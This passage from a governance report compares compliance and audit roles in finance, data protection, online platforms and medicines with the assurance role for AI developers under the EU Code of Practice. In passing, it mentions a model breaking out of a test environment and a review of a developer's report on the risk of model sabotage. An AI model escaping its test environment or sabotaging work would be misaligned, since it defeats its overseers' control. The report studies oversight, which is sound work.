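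AI companies face the same trade-off between independence and closeness to the work. An assurance holder who visits twice a year may be independent but miss that engineers have stopped running a slow test. One who sits near the engineers will hear about it sooner, but also know whose launch a bad report would delay. The SEC's solution lets the officer stay close to the work while someone outside management decides whether the officer keeps the job. This would suit AI companies well, provided the directors really are independent of the executives.

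The SEC expects a fund's compliance officer to develop the fund's policies, enforce them, and report on how well they work. In the three lines model this is second-line work, not internal audit, and Rule 38a-1 doesn't require a third line to check it. An AI company that copied only this rule would have a well-protected officer judging controls they had helped to write, so it would also need Basel's separation between compliance and audit.

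The SEC also considered requiring outside reviews of compliance. It decided not to, but kept the idea as an option if the new rules proved too weak.

Funds must also review their policies every year to assess whether they are adequate and how effectively staff carry them out. This review closely resembles the annual framework assessment in the EU Code. Funds must keep the officer's reports and records of the review for at least five years, half as long as the Code requires companies to keep their records.

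### US advisers and brokers: a name and a certificate

The companion rule for investment advisers, Rule 206(4)-7, is weaker. It requires an adviser to write compliance policies, review them every year, and name someone to administer them (FindLaw, *Compliance procedures and practices*). It doesn't give a board control over the officer's appointment or removal, or require a written report to anyone. The SEC said the officer should be senior enough to make colleagues follow the policies, but the adviser's executives can still overrule or dismiss the officer. An AI company that only names a "head of safety compliance" has done about as much as this rule requires.

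US brokers follow a different rule, set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to sign a certificate each year stating that the firm has processes to write, review, test and update its compliance policies, and that the chief executive has met the chief compliance officer in the past year to discuss those processes. A report describing the processes goes to the board and audit committee.

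The certificate makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance of how compliance works at the firm. It also gives the compliance officer some power, because a chief executive breaks FINRA's rules by signing if the officer has concluded, after consultation, that the certificate lacks an adequate basis.

But the certificate reveals little about whether the firm complies. The report has to describe the processes but "need not contain any conclusions" from carrying them out. The chief compliance officer can also be the chief executive, if that person can manage both jobs, and the required meeting then serves no purpose. An AI company could truthfully certify that it had a process for testing models before release even if that process had found serious problems with every model it tested that year. A board that receives such a certificate should also ask for the test results.

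### The UK: named holders with personal duties

After the 2008 crisis, UK regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account, partly because committees had shared responsibility for the decisions that went wrong. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime.

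The regime calls the most important jobs in a firm senior management functions. They include compliance oversight and head of internal audit, although many smaller firms outside banking don't need the second. The firm must satisfy itself that its candidate is fit for the job and then apply to the regulator, which makes its own judgement and can refuse. Buzzacott's *SMCR reforms* notes that most of these jobs require the FCA's approval before someone starts.

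The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The firm has to update it when those responsibilities change significantly. If something goes wrong, the regulator can see from the statement who was supposed to prevent it. Banks also have to make a director, normally a non-executive one, responsible for protecting the independence of internal audit. They have to assign the same responsibility for the compliance function.

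Senior managers also have a personal duty under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator can act against a manager if the firm broke a requirement, the breach fell within that manager's area, and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. The regulator has to prove all three points. Penalties include fines and, in serious cases, a ban from working in finance.

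The duty covers only each person's own responsibilities, so a head of compliance doesn't answer for every bad trade. Suppose an AI company had the same rule and its research team skipped two biological-weapons tests before a launch. The head of research would have to explain why. The assurance holder would be held responsible only for failing at their own job, for example by never looking at the logs or by finding that the tests were skipped and not telling the board.

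Personal liability gives the person in the role a strong reason to put concerns in writing, and makes it easier to refuse when an executive asks for a softer report. It may also encourage people to produce paperwork mainly to protect themselves, and put off good candidates in a field that has few. US regulators are more cautious about imposing it. In 2022, FINRA reminded brokers that chief compliance officers don't automatically have a supervisor's duties or liability.

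### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The UK is now cutting back parts of the regime. Consultations opened in July 2025 as part of a drive to reduce regulatory burdens on financial firms, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. The government intends to keep what it calls a strong and effective framework of individual accountability.

The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and the most relevant one is about temporary cover. A firm used to have twelve weeks to both apply for a new senior manager's approval and receive it. It now has twelve weeks just to apply, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides (HFW, 2026). The conduct rules for senior managers apply to that person from the start. An AI company could use a similar arrangement if its assurance holder left suddenly, so the post wouldn't stay empty in the weeks before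 a launch.

On 22 October 2026 the regulators went further and proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Under certification, firms themselves must check and confirm the fitness of staff below the senior managers.

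The regulators also want far fewer roles to face enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). For some senior posts, the FCA would replace prior approval with a notification from the company. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* quotes lawyers who warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. Heads of compliance and internal audit will still need approval if the regulators keep their posts on the shorter list of roles that require it.

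Legislation requires approval, but the government plans to remove that requirement from legislation so that the regulators can write more flexible rules, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*. The Financial Services and Markets Bill had not yet taken effect in November 2026. Salem and Borley (2026) argued in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* that the bill could make the regulator faster.

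Ireland is moving in the same direction. Its central bank plans a 60% cut in the number of roles that need vetting, after an external review found its list significantly longer than those of other countries, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

Much of the pressure for these reforms comes from the cost of covering so many people and the delays in hiring. The reforms are not evidence that prior approval failed for the most important roles. Both problems would be less serious in AI, because the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code applies to few companies, and each might put forward one person. But the AI Office would find it harder to judge the candidates, since the role is new and few people have a record in it.

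### Which of these protections the EU Code has

The EU Code comes closest to finance in how it divides the work, but it contains much less about the position of the person who does it.

| Feature in finance | Counterpart in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Separate compliance and internal audit functions (Basel) | Close: support and monitoring is a separate responsibility from assurance |
| Internal audit reviews the compliance function (Basel) | Implied: assurance covers the company's risk processes, which include monitoring |
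| Auditors' right to see any record and question any employee (Basel) | Partial: the board and executives oversee whether the holder has enough access, but the holder has no explicit right to it |
| Yearly review of adequacy and implementation (SEC rules) | Close: the framework assessment in Measure 1.3 |
| Written yearly report to the board (Rule 38a-1) | Partial: the board must receive assurance, but in no set form and at no set interval |
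| Private meeting with independent directors (Rule 38a-1) | None |
| Board control of appointment, pay and removal (Rule 38a-1) | None |
| Ban on coercing or misleading the officer (Rule 38a-1) | Partial: one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities |
| Yearly certificate from the chief executive (FINRA Rule 3130) | None |
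| Notice to the supervisor when the holder leaves, with reasons (Basel) | None |
| Statement of responsibilities for the regulator (UK) | Partial: the safety framework describes who is responsible for what, and the AI Office receives a copy |
| Regulator's approval before appointment (UK) | None |
| Personal duty to take reasonable steps (UK) | None: the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the company |

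A signatory can fill many of these gaps itself. Its board could resolve now that only the independent directors may dismiss the assurance holder, that they will meet the holder alone every quarter, and that the holder can read the minutes of any launch meeting. It could also promise to tell the AI Office whenever a holder leaves, and why. These steps would take little effort and would protect the holder considerably as long as the board kept its word. But a board can reverse its own resolutions, which is one reason financial regulation includes such protections.

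Prior approval and personal liability, by contrast, need a public authority with legal powers. A company can write a duty to take reasonable steps into the role holder's contract, but the company itself would have to enforce it, and it would have little reason to punish a holder for keeping quiet about the company's own failures.

### How far the comparison with finance holds

Finance has detailed rules that a checker can apply. For example, an investor who orders fund shares before the fund sets its daily price gets that day's price, and one who orders afterwards gets the next day's. A compliance officer can catch late trading by comparing the time of each order with the price the investor received. AI has no comparable rule for how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, or for which questions would reveal that a model gives too much.

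Auditors in finance also have settled methods and long experience, while many tests of AI models are only a few years old. An auditor can confirm that a model scored below the company's limit without knowing whether a model with that score is safe. A chief audit executive from a bank won't be able to determine that if the field as a whole can't.

This objection is right about model tests, but it makes finance sound more exact than it is. When a fund owns shares traded in Tokyo, that market closes hours before the fund sets its price in New York, and important news may break in between. The fund then has to estimate what the shares are worth, with no correct answer to check against that evening. The SEC therefore requires the fund to watch for such events, decide in advance when market prices are no longer reliable, use a set method for its estimates, and regularly review the method's accuracy.

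A checker can examine all of this without knowing the right price. Bank auditors review the mathematical models that banks use to measure risk in a similar way. The Basel Committee has them check how the bank approves and maintains these models, and whether the data behind them is reliable and independent.

The same approach works for many of the promises AI companies make, because those promises concern what people in the company do. An auditor could check who can copy the model's weights and whether former employees still have access. They could find out whether anyone raised the score that counts as dangerous after seeing the results, who approved each exception to the framework, and how long known weaknesses went unfixed. If a safety researcher objected to a launch, the auditor could trace how far up the company the objection went. Auditors can do all of this before the science of model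 testing matures, and a company that fails these checks has a serious problem even if its tests are good.

Finance is a weaker guide to how AI companies can learn from mistakes. A fund that estimates share prices while the Tokyo market is closed can see how far off it was when the market reopens the next morning. An AI company may release a model that passed every test and never find out whether it would have helped someone build a weapon, or find out only after an attack. Years of clean audits would therefore be poor evidence that the tests work. The company needs other ways to find errors, such as paying outside specialists to try to defeat its safeguards.

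AI companies also change faster than banks. If a company releases several models a year, an annual audit plan could be out of date within months. In finance, the Basel Committee accepts that auditors may need to update their plans more than once a year, and the SEC advises interim reviews after significant events. For an AI company, each major release should probably count as a significant event.

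Finance's safeguards also depend on supervisors who can inspect and penalise banks. The AI Office has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models in the EU, but the Accord has no equivalent supervisor. A company that signed only the Accord could give its checker every title and reporting line in the Basel principles, and nobody outside would have the power to find out whether managers listened to the checker. The system can fail even with supervisors. Wells Fargo had compliance, risk and audit functions throughout the years when its staff opened accounts customers hadn't asked for.

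AI companies have good reason to adopt finance's rules on access, reporting and removal now, because those rules don't depend on knowing how to measure a model's risk. Audits of a company's conduct can also start now, but they meet only part of the EU Code's requirement, which also covers whether the tests are adequate. Whoever holds the assurance role should report with confidence on the sign-offs, access lists and exceptions they have checked, and separately tell the board how much anyone knows about whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

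## Designated compliance roles in data protection, online platforms and medicines

EU law also makes companies outside finance appoint people to check or certify what they do. A data protection officer takes no instructions on how to do the job. Compliance officers at the largest online platforms monitor systemic risks, and some of them work for companies that signed the EU Code. A medicines manufacturer can't sell a batch until a "qualified person" has certified it, so that person can block a sale, which auditors normally can't do.

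### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to appoint a data protection officer in any of these situations:

- It is a public authority, other than a court acting as a court.
- Its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale.
- Its core activities include large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions.

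National law can go further than the GDPR. In 2018, Germany required a data protection officer at any company with at least ten people working on automated processing of personal data. The GDPR's own criteria depend on what an organisation does with data and do not exempt small companies, whereas the EU Code's lighter rule for assurance is based on company size.

Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the data protection officer advises the organisation on data protection law, monitors whether it follows that law and its own policies, and acts as the regulator's contact point. This is second-line work. The organisation remains responsible for complying and can overrule the officer's advice.

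Article 38 of the GDPR bars an organisation from instructing its data protection officer on how to do the officer's tasks, so a chief executive can ask for a review of a new product but can't dictate its conclusion. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation must give the officer resources and access to the data, and must not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

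These protections cover outside contractors as well as employees. They also apply when an organisation appoints an officer voluntarily, as Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer* points out, so a company can't adopt the title without the protections. Nothing in the EU Code or the Accord prevents a signatory from creating an assurance role without such protections.

The officer also has a duty to cooperate with the regulator and can consult it on any matter. The officer's duty of secrecy doesn't rule out asking the regulator for advice, as EU data protection regulators made clear in guidelines issued in 2017. The EU Code creates no such channel between the assurance holder and the AI Office. A signatory could create one by naming the holder as a contact and promising not to vet what the holder tells the Office.

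The European Commission proposed two sets of amendments to the GDPR in 2025, mainly to reduce paperwork and make data easier to use. Neither would change Articles 37 to 39, which cover the data protection officer. In the UK, a bill that would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" lapsed in 2024, and the 2025 data protection reforms kept the role.

### The X-FAB ruling and conflicting posts

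A data protection officer can have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interest. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what counts as a conflict in a German case about an employee of the chipmaker X-FAB, whom the court calls FC. FC chaired X-FAB's works council, which represents staff, and became the company's data protection officer in 2015. X-FAB removed FC as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection regulator in Thuringia. FC sued and won in two German courts before the case reached the CJEU.

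The GDPR forbids employers from dismissing data protection officers for performing their tasks, but an employer can still give another reason, such as a reorganisation. German law closes most of that gap by requiring just cause for any dismissal. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that countries may give this extra protection, as long as it does not keep an officer in post who is no longer qualified or has a conflict of interest.

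A data protection officer can't also hold a post that would involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts decide case by case whether a post creates such a conflict. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB, holding that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the officer's role because the council decides which employee data to request and how to handle it.

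The test rules out most senior operational posts. The law firm Matheson, in *Two hats, many clashes?*, gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples. The regulators' guidelines also list the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT. A head of human resources who was also the data protection officer would decide what records to keep about staff and then judge whether keeping them was lawful.

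Heading other control functions can also conflict with the data protection officer's role. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed the compliance, risk management and audit departments. These departments handled personal data, and their head could not independently supervise how they did it.

An AI company could apply the same test to its assurance holder by asking who decides what its safety tests are for and how staff run them. That would exclude the chief scientist, the head of model evaluation, the head of product, and whoever wrote the safety framework. It would also exclude people with less obvious power, such as a researcher who votes on the company's release committee and would have to check whether that committee followed the framework. FC had the same conflict, because FC was not a manager but took part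 in decisions that the data protection officer had to review.

This would give signatories the explicit rule on conflicts that Measure 8.1 of the EU Code lacks. It wouldn't deal with other threats to independence, such as a large shareholding or friendship with the people who run the tests.

### Compliance officers at the largest online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest EU precedent for the assurance role. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Providers must assess the systemic risks of these services every year, including risks to elections, public health and children, and take measures to reduce them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run such services and have signed the EU Code.

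Prighter's *Article 41 Compliance function* reproduces the rules on who monitors compliance inside the company. Each provider must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough "authority, stature and resources". The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about systemic risks or breaches. The provider must give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and the national regulator.

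The company can't remove the head of compliance without the management body's approval. This protection is weaker than the US rule for investment funds, which requires the consent of a majority of independent directors. A platform's management body may include the executives whom the head has criticised.

Compliance officers must monitor whether the company meets its legal duties and keeps its commitments under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct. They must also ensure that the company identifies its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. That makes them partly responsible for the result, so in the EU Code's terms their role is support and monitoring. An AI company with such a team can't turn it into an assurance provider just by renaming it.

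Article 37, which Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces, requires the provider to pay for a yearly audit by an independent outside auditor. The auditor can't have sold the provider related services in the previous twelve months. It also can't accept a fee that depends on the result or do these audits for the same provider for more than ten years in a row. The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

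The two roles meet at several stages:

1. During the year, compliance officers monitor the company's obligations, which should lead it to set up internal controls.
2. Before the audit, the company gives the auditor details of those controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The compliance officers organise the company's side of the audit.
3. The auditor chooses its own methods and rates each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It also rates the compliance function itself.
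4. If the result isn't positive, the auditor recommends repairs. The company has a month to adopt a report on what it will do, and must give reasons for anything it won't do.

Auditing the compliance function follows the same principle as the Basel Committee's rule that internal audit should review compliance. AI companies could also easily copy the requirement to explain each refusal. For example, a board could require the head of research to answer every finding from the assurance holder in writing within a month.

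The benchmarks used in online platform audits are a weak point. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) requires reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, but also requires auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. An auditor who finds a benchmark too easy can add a comment, but the rating stays positive. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that many platforms had set benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit in the first year of audits.

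### What the platform audits found

Auditors have mostly approved of platforms' compliance functions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second year. On each of Article 41's seven paragraphs, between 88% and 96% of the ratings were positive, and all the negative ratings were for one platform. In the first year, the paragraph on the head of compliance received the most remarks, with 5% of ratings negative and 16% positive with comments.

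The same audits reached a negative overall opinion on 19 of the 23 services, so a good compliance function evidently doesn't guarantee that a company complies. However, a single breach is enough for a negative overall opinion, and only 6% of ratings on individual obligations were negative.

Auditors also had trouble finding evidence of how the functions worked. KPMG reports missing approvals from heads of compliance and poor records of the functions' authority and reporting lines. Where governance controls were absent, auditors often had to switch to substantive testing, which examines what happened directly instead of testing the controls meant to govern it. KPMG audits some platforms itself, so it has a stake in the audit system, but these findings are unfavorable to its clients.

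The first audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows that a company can get a positive rating despite its auditor's doubts. In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the consultancy FTI Consulting rated the company positively on the requirement for a compliance function with sufficient authority and stature. Yet FTI wrote that it "has not been clear" whether the function had either, because other parts of the business repeatedly delayed answering the function's requests. FTI suggested that the business might still have been adapting to the new rules. It based its confidence partly on policy documents and on how open the compliance staff had been with the auditors.

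FTI could easily confirm that X had a compliance officer, a charter and a reporting line to the chief executive. The officer's authority is harder to confirm from documents, but the delays were good evidence about it. An auditor of an AI company could count how many days each team took to answer the assurance holder, and report long delays as a finding.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI, which audited X, was the only auditor in the first year to give negative ratings on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the others had checked procedures and paperwork without judging whether the measures were good enough. A larger flaw was that X was able to decline FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing an open Commission investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hire a different auditor, BDO.

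An industry group advises auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is already investigating, and BDO followed this guidance. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. When auditors withhold a conclusion, the company gets no independent opinion on a duty where regulators already suspect a problem.

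Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules on other audits require it periodically. X's motives aren't public. But Article 41 requires the management body to approve the removal of a head of compliance, while Article 37 has no similar protection for an auditor who reports negative findings. Companies hiring external auditors under the Accord could avoid both problems with a contract that requires the auditor to keep reporting to the board during an investigation, and requires the independent directors to approve any change of auditor and publish their reasons.

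### The qualified person for medicines

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a medicines manufacturer in the EU may not put any batch on sale until its qualified person has certified it. An online platform, by contrast, can launch a feature despite its compliance officer's warning.

The directive normally requires a qualified person to have a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and about two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer. The manufacturer must give the qualified person the facilities to do the job, and tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly.

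Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice describes the release of a batch of medicine in three steps. Staff check how the company made and tested the batch. The qualified person then certifies, in a register that inspectors can examine, that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice and with its marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell the medicine. The company moves the batch into saleable stock only after this certification. Until then, it keeps the batch apart, either physically or with a computer system that blocks its release.

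Under Annex 16, the qualified person can rely on other people's work instead of repeating every test, provided they have continuing grounds to trust the system that produced that work. They can still certify a batch after an unexpected event during manufacture if the batch meets its registered specifications and an investigation shows that the event's effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

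Under this arrangement, a qualified person who has doubts can keep a batch in the warehouse by doing nothing, whereas a product normally ships on schedule unless an auditor intervenes. An AI company could build the same default into its software by blocking customer access to a new model until an authorised person enters a certificate for that exact version. A manager in a hurry would then need that person's signature, and couldn't go ahead just because no one had objected yet.

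The comparison has limits. A qualified person checks a batch against specifications that a regulator has already approved, usually after clinical trials. An AI company writes its own safety framework, so its certifier would have no regulator-approved standard to apply. Batches of a medicine are also meant to be identical, while each new model is different. And a certificate issued before sale would not address dangers that arise during development, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

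The role also doesn't guarantee independence from the people who make the product, since EU guidance lets the head of production or quality control serve as the qualified person. If an AI company's assurance holder signed off on every launch, that sign-off would itself be a control, and somebody else would have to examine it.

It would be better for a senior person in the second line to sign the certificates and for the assurance holder to review a sample of them. Managers can ignore an assurance holder who has no veto. To prevent this, the company can give the holder the right to take an urgent concern to the board before a launch, and require the launch to wait until the board has answered.

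Qualified persons also face more serious personal consequences than the other officers. National authorities can suspend them once proceedings begin against them for failing in their duties, and some countries' laws allow criminal penalties. The table compares them with the other roles.

| | Data protection officer | Head of compliance at a large platform | Qualified person for medicines | Assurance holder under the EU Code |
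|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The organisation appoints someone with expert knowledge and gives the regulator their contact details | The management body ensures that the person is qualified; the company gives regulators their name | The manufacturer appoints someone with the degree and experience the law requires | The company chooses, with no set qualifications; a smaller company's board can do the work itself |
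| Independence | No instructions, no dismissal or penalty for doing the job, and no conflicting posts | Independent of operations; removal needs the management body's approval | The manufacturer must provide the means to do the job, but the person can also run production | Implied by the Code's examples, with no explicit rule |
| Contact with the regulator | Must cooperate, and acts as contact point | Must cooperate | Keeps a register that inspectors can examine | None required |
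| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, by withholding certification | None |
| Personal liability | None under the GDPR, which fines organisations | None under the DSA, which fines providers | Possible suspension, and other penalties under national law | None under the Code or the AI Act's rules for these models |

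## Choosing who holds the role and securing its independence

Neither the EU Code nor the Accord specifies exactly whom a company should appoint or protects that person from dismissal. A signatory has to settle both questions itself, along with staffing, pay and access. These decisions affect one another, since even a well-qualified appointee can do little if the head of research controls their budget.

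### Five candidates for the role

The table compares five candidates by how well they fit Measure 8.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, and by their risk of self-review bias. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) use that term for the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work.

| Candidate | Fit with the EU Code | Risk of self-review |
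|---|---|---|
| Chief audit executive | Good: the Code gives this post as an example | Low, unless the person recently worked on the tests or the framework |
| Compliance officer | Possible: the Code doesn't mention the post, but "relevant party" is broad enough to include it | High if the officer also monitors the framework |
| Safety executive | Poor: the Code gives a similar post as an example for support and monitoring | High |
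| Board sub-committee | Good on paper: the Code gives it as an example | Low for the tests, but the directors may end up reporting to themselves |
| Outside firm | Partial: the Code treats external assurance as support for the holder | Low, unless the firm designed or sold the controls |

A larger company should normally choose a chief audit executive for the role. Many companies already have a compliance officer who could take it instead, but only after handing the monitoring to someone else.

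The board needs its assurance from someone other than the safety executive, even though that executive often knows the most about the tests. The Code lists a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" among the people who could handle support and monitoring, and someone with that title has probably written the framework or runs the team that maintains it.

A board sub-committee is better at receiving assurance than providing it. If the risk committee both oversees systemic risk and holds the assurance role, it receives no independent assurance.

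An outside firm that is independent of the company's managers can still depend on the company's fees. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic risk obligations. A firm that specialises in auditing these providers would have few possible clients, and losing one could hurt it badly. The board should therefore ask what share of the firm's income the contract would provide.

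A small company can use the Code's lighter rule and have its board do the assessment. The best person to lead it is a non-executive director who neither founded the company nor represents a large investor, because founders and investors both gain from a launch. The director should personally choose any outside specialist who reruns the tests, because a safety lead who did the hiring would be choosing who checks their own work.

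### Schuett's case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest argument for giving this work to internal audit. It starts with non-executive directors, who work part-time and rely for information on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

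Schuett expects three benefits, one of which is that auditors would find weak practices. A company may never test for a particular dangerous ability, or its results may not carry over from the laboratory to real use. The people who built the model may also play down a worrying score. Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of other developers, challenge how staff interpret the results, and hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They could also check whether staff take seriously the framework's promises to pause, since a pause would be very expensive and everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

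Internal audit would also keep the board better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Schuett claims only that gaps in what a board knows can have serious consequences, not that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

Internal auditors could also be a contact point for employees with concerns. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for speaking up could go to an auditor outside the management chain without taking sensitive information out of the company. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

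The article also admits several limits:

- Friction. Staff may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and audits can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months.
- Capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper.
- Skills. Few people know both AI and internal audit.
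- False comfort. A company may care more about being seen to have auditors than about what they find. Schuett raises this only in a footnote.

Schuett argues that the delays audits cause can be in the company's own interest, and cites Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because an audit of safety tests wouldn't normally look for factual errors in a demonstration. Schuett suggests adding outside auditors and testers to address the risk of capture, and training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing to address the shortage of skills.

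The risk of false comfort needs a comparable reply but does not get one. According to the same article, the first developer to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the good publicity. A company can get that publicity by announcing the appointment, before the auditor has checked anything.

Schuett concludes that the benefits of internal audit outweigh its limits, but that regulation will eventually be necessary because developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". The argument is based on how internal audit works in other industries, since no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function at the time. It is convincing that somebody should do this work, but how well a particular audit team does it will depend heavily on its staff and the terms they work under.

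### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced staff

A company can employ its auditors, hire a firm to supply them, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement:

| Risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or doubtful independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Missing expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
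| High cost or inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company and can follow a problem until someone fixes it. They also work inside its existing security systems. But outsiders may suspect that the company is just checking itself, and building a team takes time and money.

An outside firm can start sooner and brings established methods, but it knows less about how the company operates. It also needs access to secrets that the company may be unwilling to share, and the audit is less useful without them.

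With co-sourcing, the internal team controls the charter, the audit plan and the reports, and outside specialists join particular audits. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked in a similar way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This protects secrets, but the reviewer has to trust many of the answers.

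The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they make co-sourcing look somewhat better than it is. According to the paper, the main drawback of co-sourcing is the work of coordinating two groups and deciding who is responsible for each finding, but the table of ratings has no column for that.

Companies can also change arrangements as they grow. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British app-based bank, which fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to co-sourcing, and had a largely in-house function by 2024. An AI start-up could follow the same path, although it would have to share secrets more dangerous than Monzo's with its first auditors.

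Whatever the mix, Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists as needs change. The Basel Committee takes a similar view of banks and also advises them not to give internal audit work to their external auditor. An Accord signatory should follow that advice, because a firm that staffed the company's internal checking team would be a poor choice to assess that team from outside.

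### The charter, hiring and removal

The board should grant the holder's authority in writing. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) warns that without a clear mandate, people may disagree about what the auditors can examine and what services they provide. In banks, the head of internal audit drafts a charter, which the board approves. The Basel Committee expects the charter to cover the function's scope, whom it reports to, when it can hire outside experts, and how it works with the external auditor. Everyone in the company should be able to read the charter, so that an engineer asked for test logs can see that the auditor is entitled to them.

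Before hiring anyone, the board and senior managers should agree on a job description that sets out the necessary qualifications, as the IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024) recommends. They should also plan for succession, which is particularly important in AI because a replacement with the right mix of skills could take months to find.

The board should then control the holder's appointment, pay and removal, as the IIA (2016) advised. Managers can still influence the holder through the yearly performance review, in which the IIA expects senior management to take part. The IIA warns against basing that review mainly on the opinions of managers whose work the auditor examines. The head of research may report that the auditors were rude or slow, but shouldn't decide their rating. The number of findings is also a bad measure, since it rewards auditors for reporting trivial ones.

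A signatory can borrow the US fund rule and require independent directors' consent to remove the holder. The Basel Committee suggests that when a bank's head of internal audit leaves, the supervisor consider meeting them to discuss the reasons. An AI company could offer the AI Office the same opportunity. The holder's contract should then state that no confidentiality clause prevents them from speaking to the Office about their departure.

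The board should set the dates of its private meetings with the holder a year ahead. If the holder has to ask for a meeting, the request alerts the chief executive that something is wrong.

### Access, budget and computing power

Auditors in other industries expect to see everything they need. At an AI company, unrestricted copying of model weights or security details would create a risk of its own. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of information by how sensitive they are and what auditors lose without them:

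- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, so auditors should have all of it.
- Procedural information, such as system documentation, is moderately sensitive. Without it, auditors can't judge whether a control's design is sound.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedures.
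- Technical information, such as model weights, logs and test results, is the most sensitive. Without it, auditors can't give meaningful assurance about the model itself.

A company can give auditors access to technical information and still protect it by having them work in a secure room, limiting how long they have access, and recording what they do. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let the evaluator Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

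The terms of appointment should make access the default and allow only the board or its committee to refuse it, with written reasons. Otherwise the head of security could block an awkward audit by calling the evidence too sensitive. If the board refuses, the holder should report what they couldn't see and give only limited assurance on that subject.

The holder's budget should be based on the audit plan. According to the Basel Committee, a board's approval of a plan implies that the money for it will be available, and the budget should be flexible enough to cover changes in risk. An AI company should reserve some money for an unexpected incident or an early launch.

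The auditors' budget needs a separate line for computing power. METR's template framework for AI developers calls for the company's evaluation teams to have enough capacity to rerun tests when necessary. Without a reserved share, auditors will compete with those teams for computing power just before a launch, when demand is high.

### A waiting period for former team members

The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. The Basel Committee requires a "sufficiently long" gap but does not specify its length.

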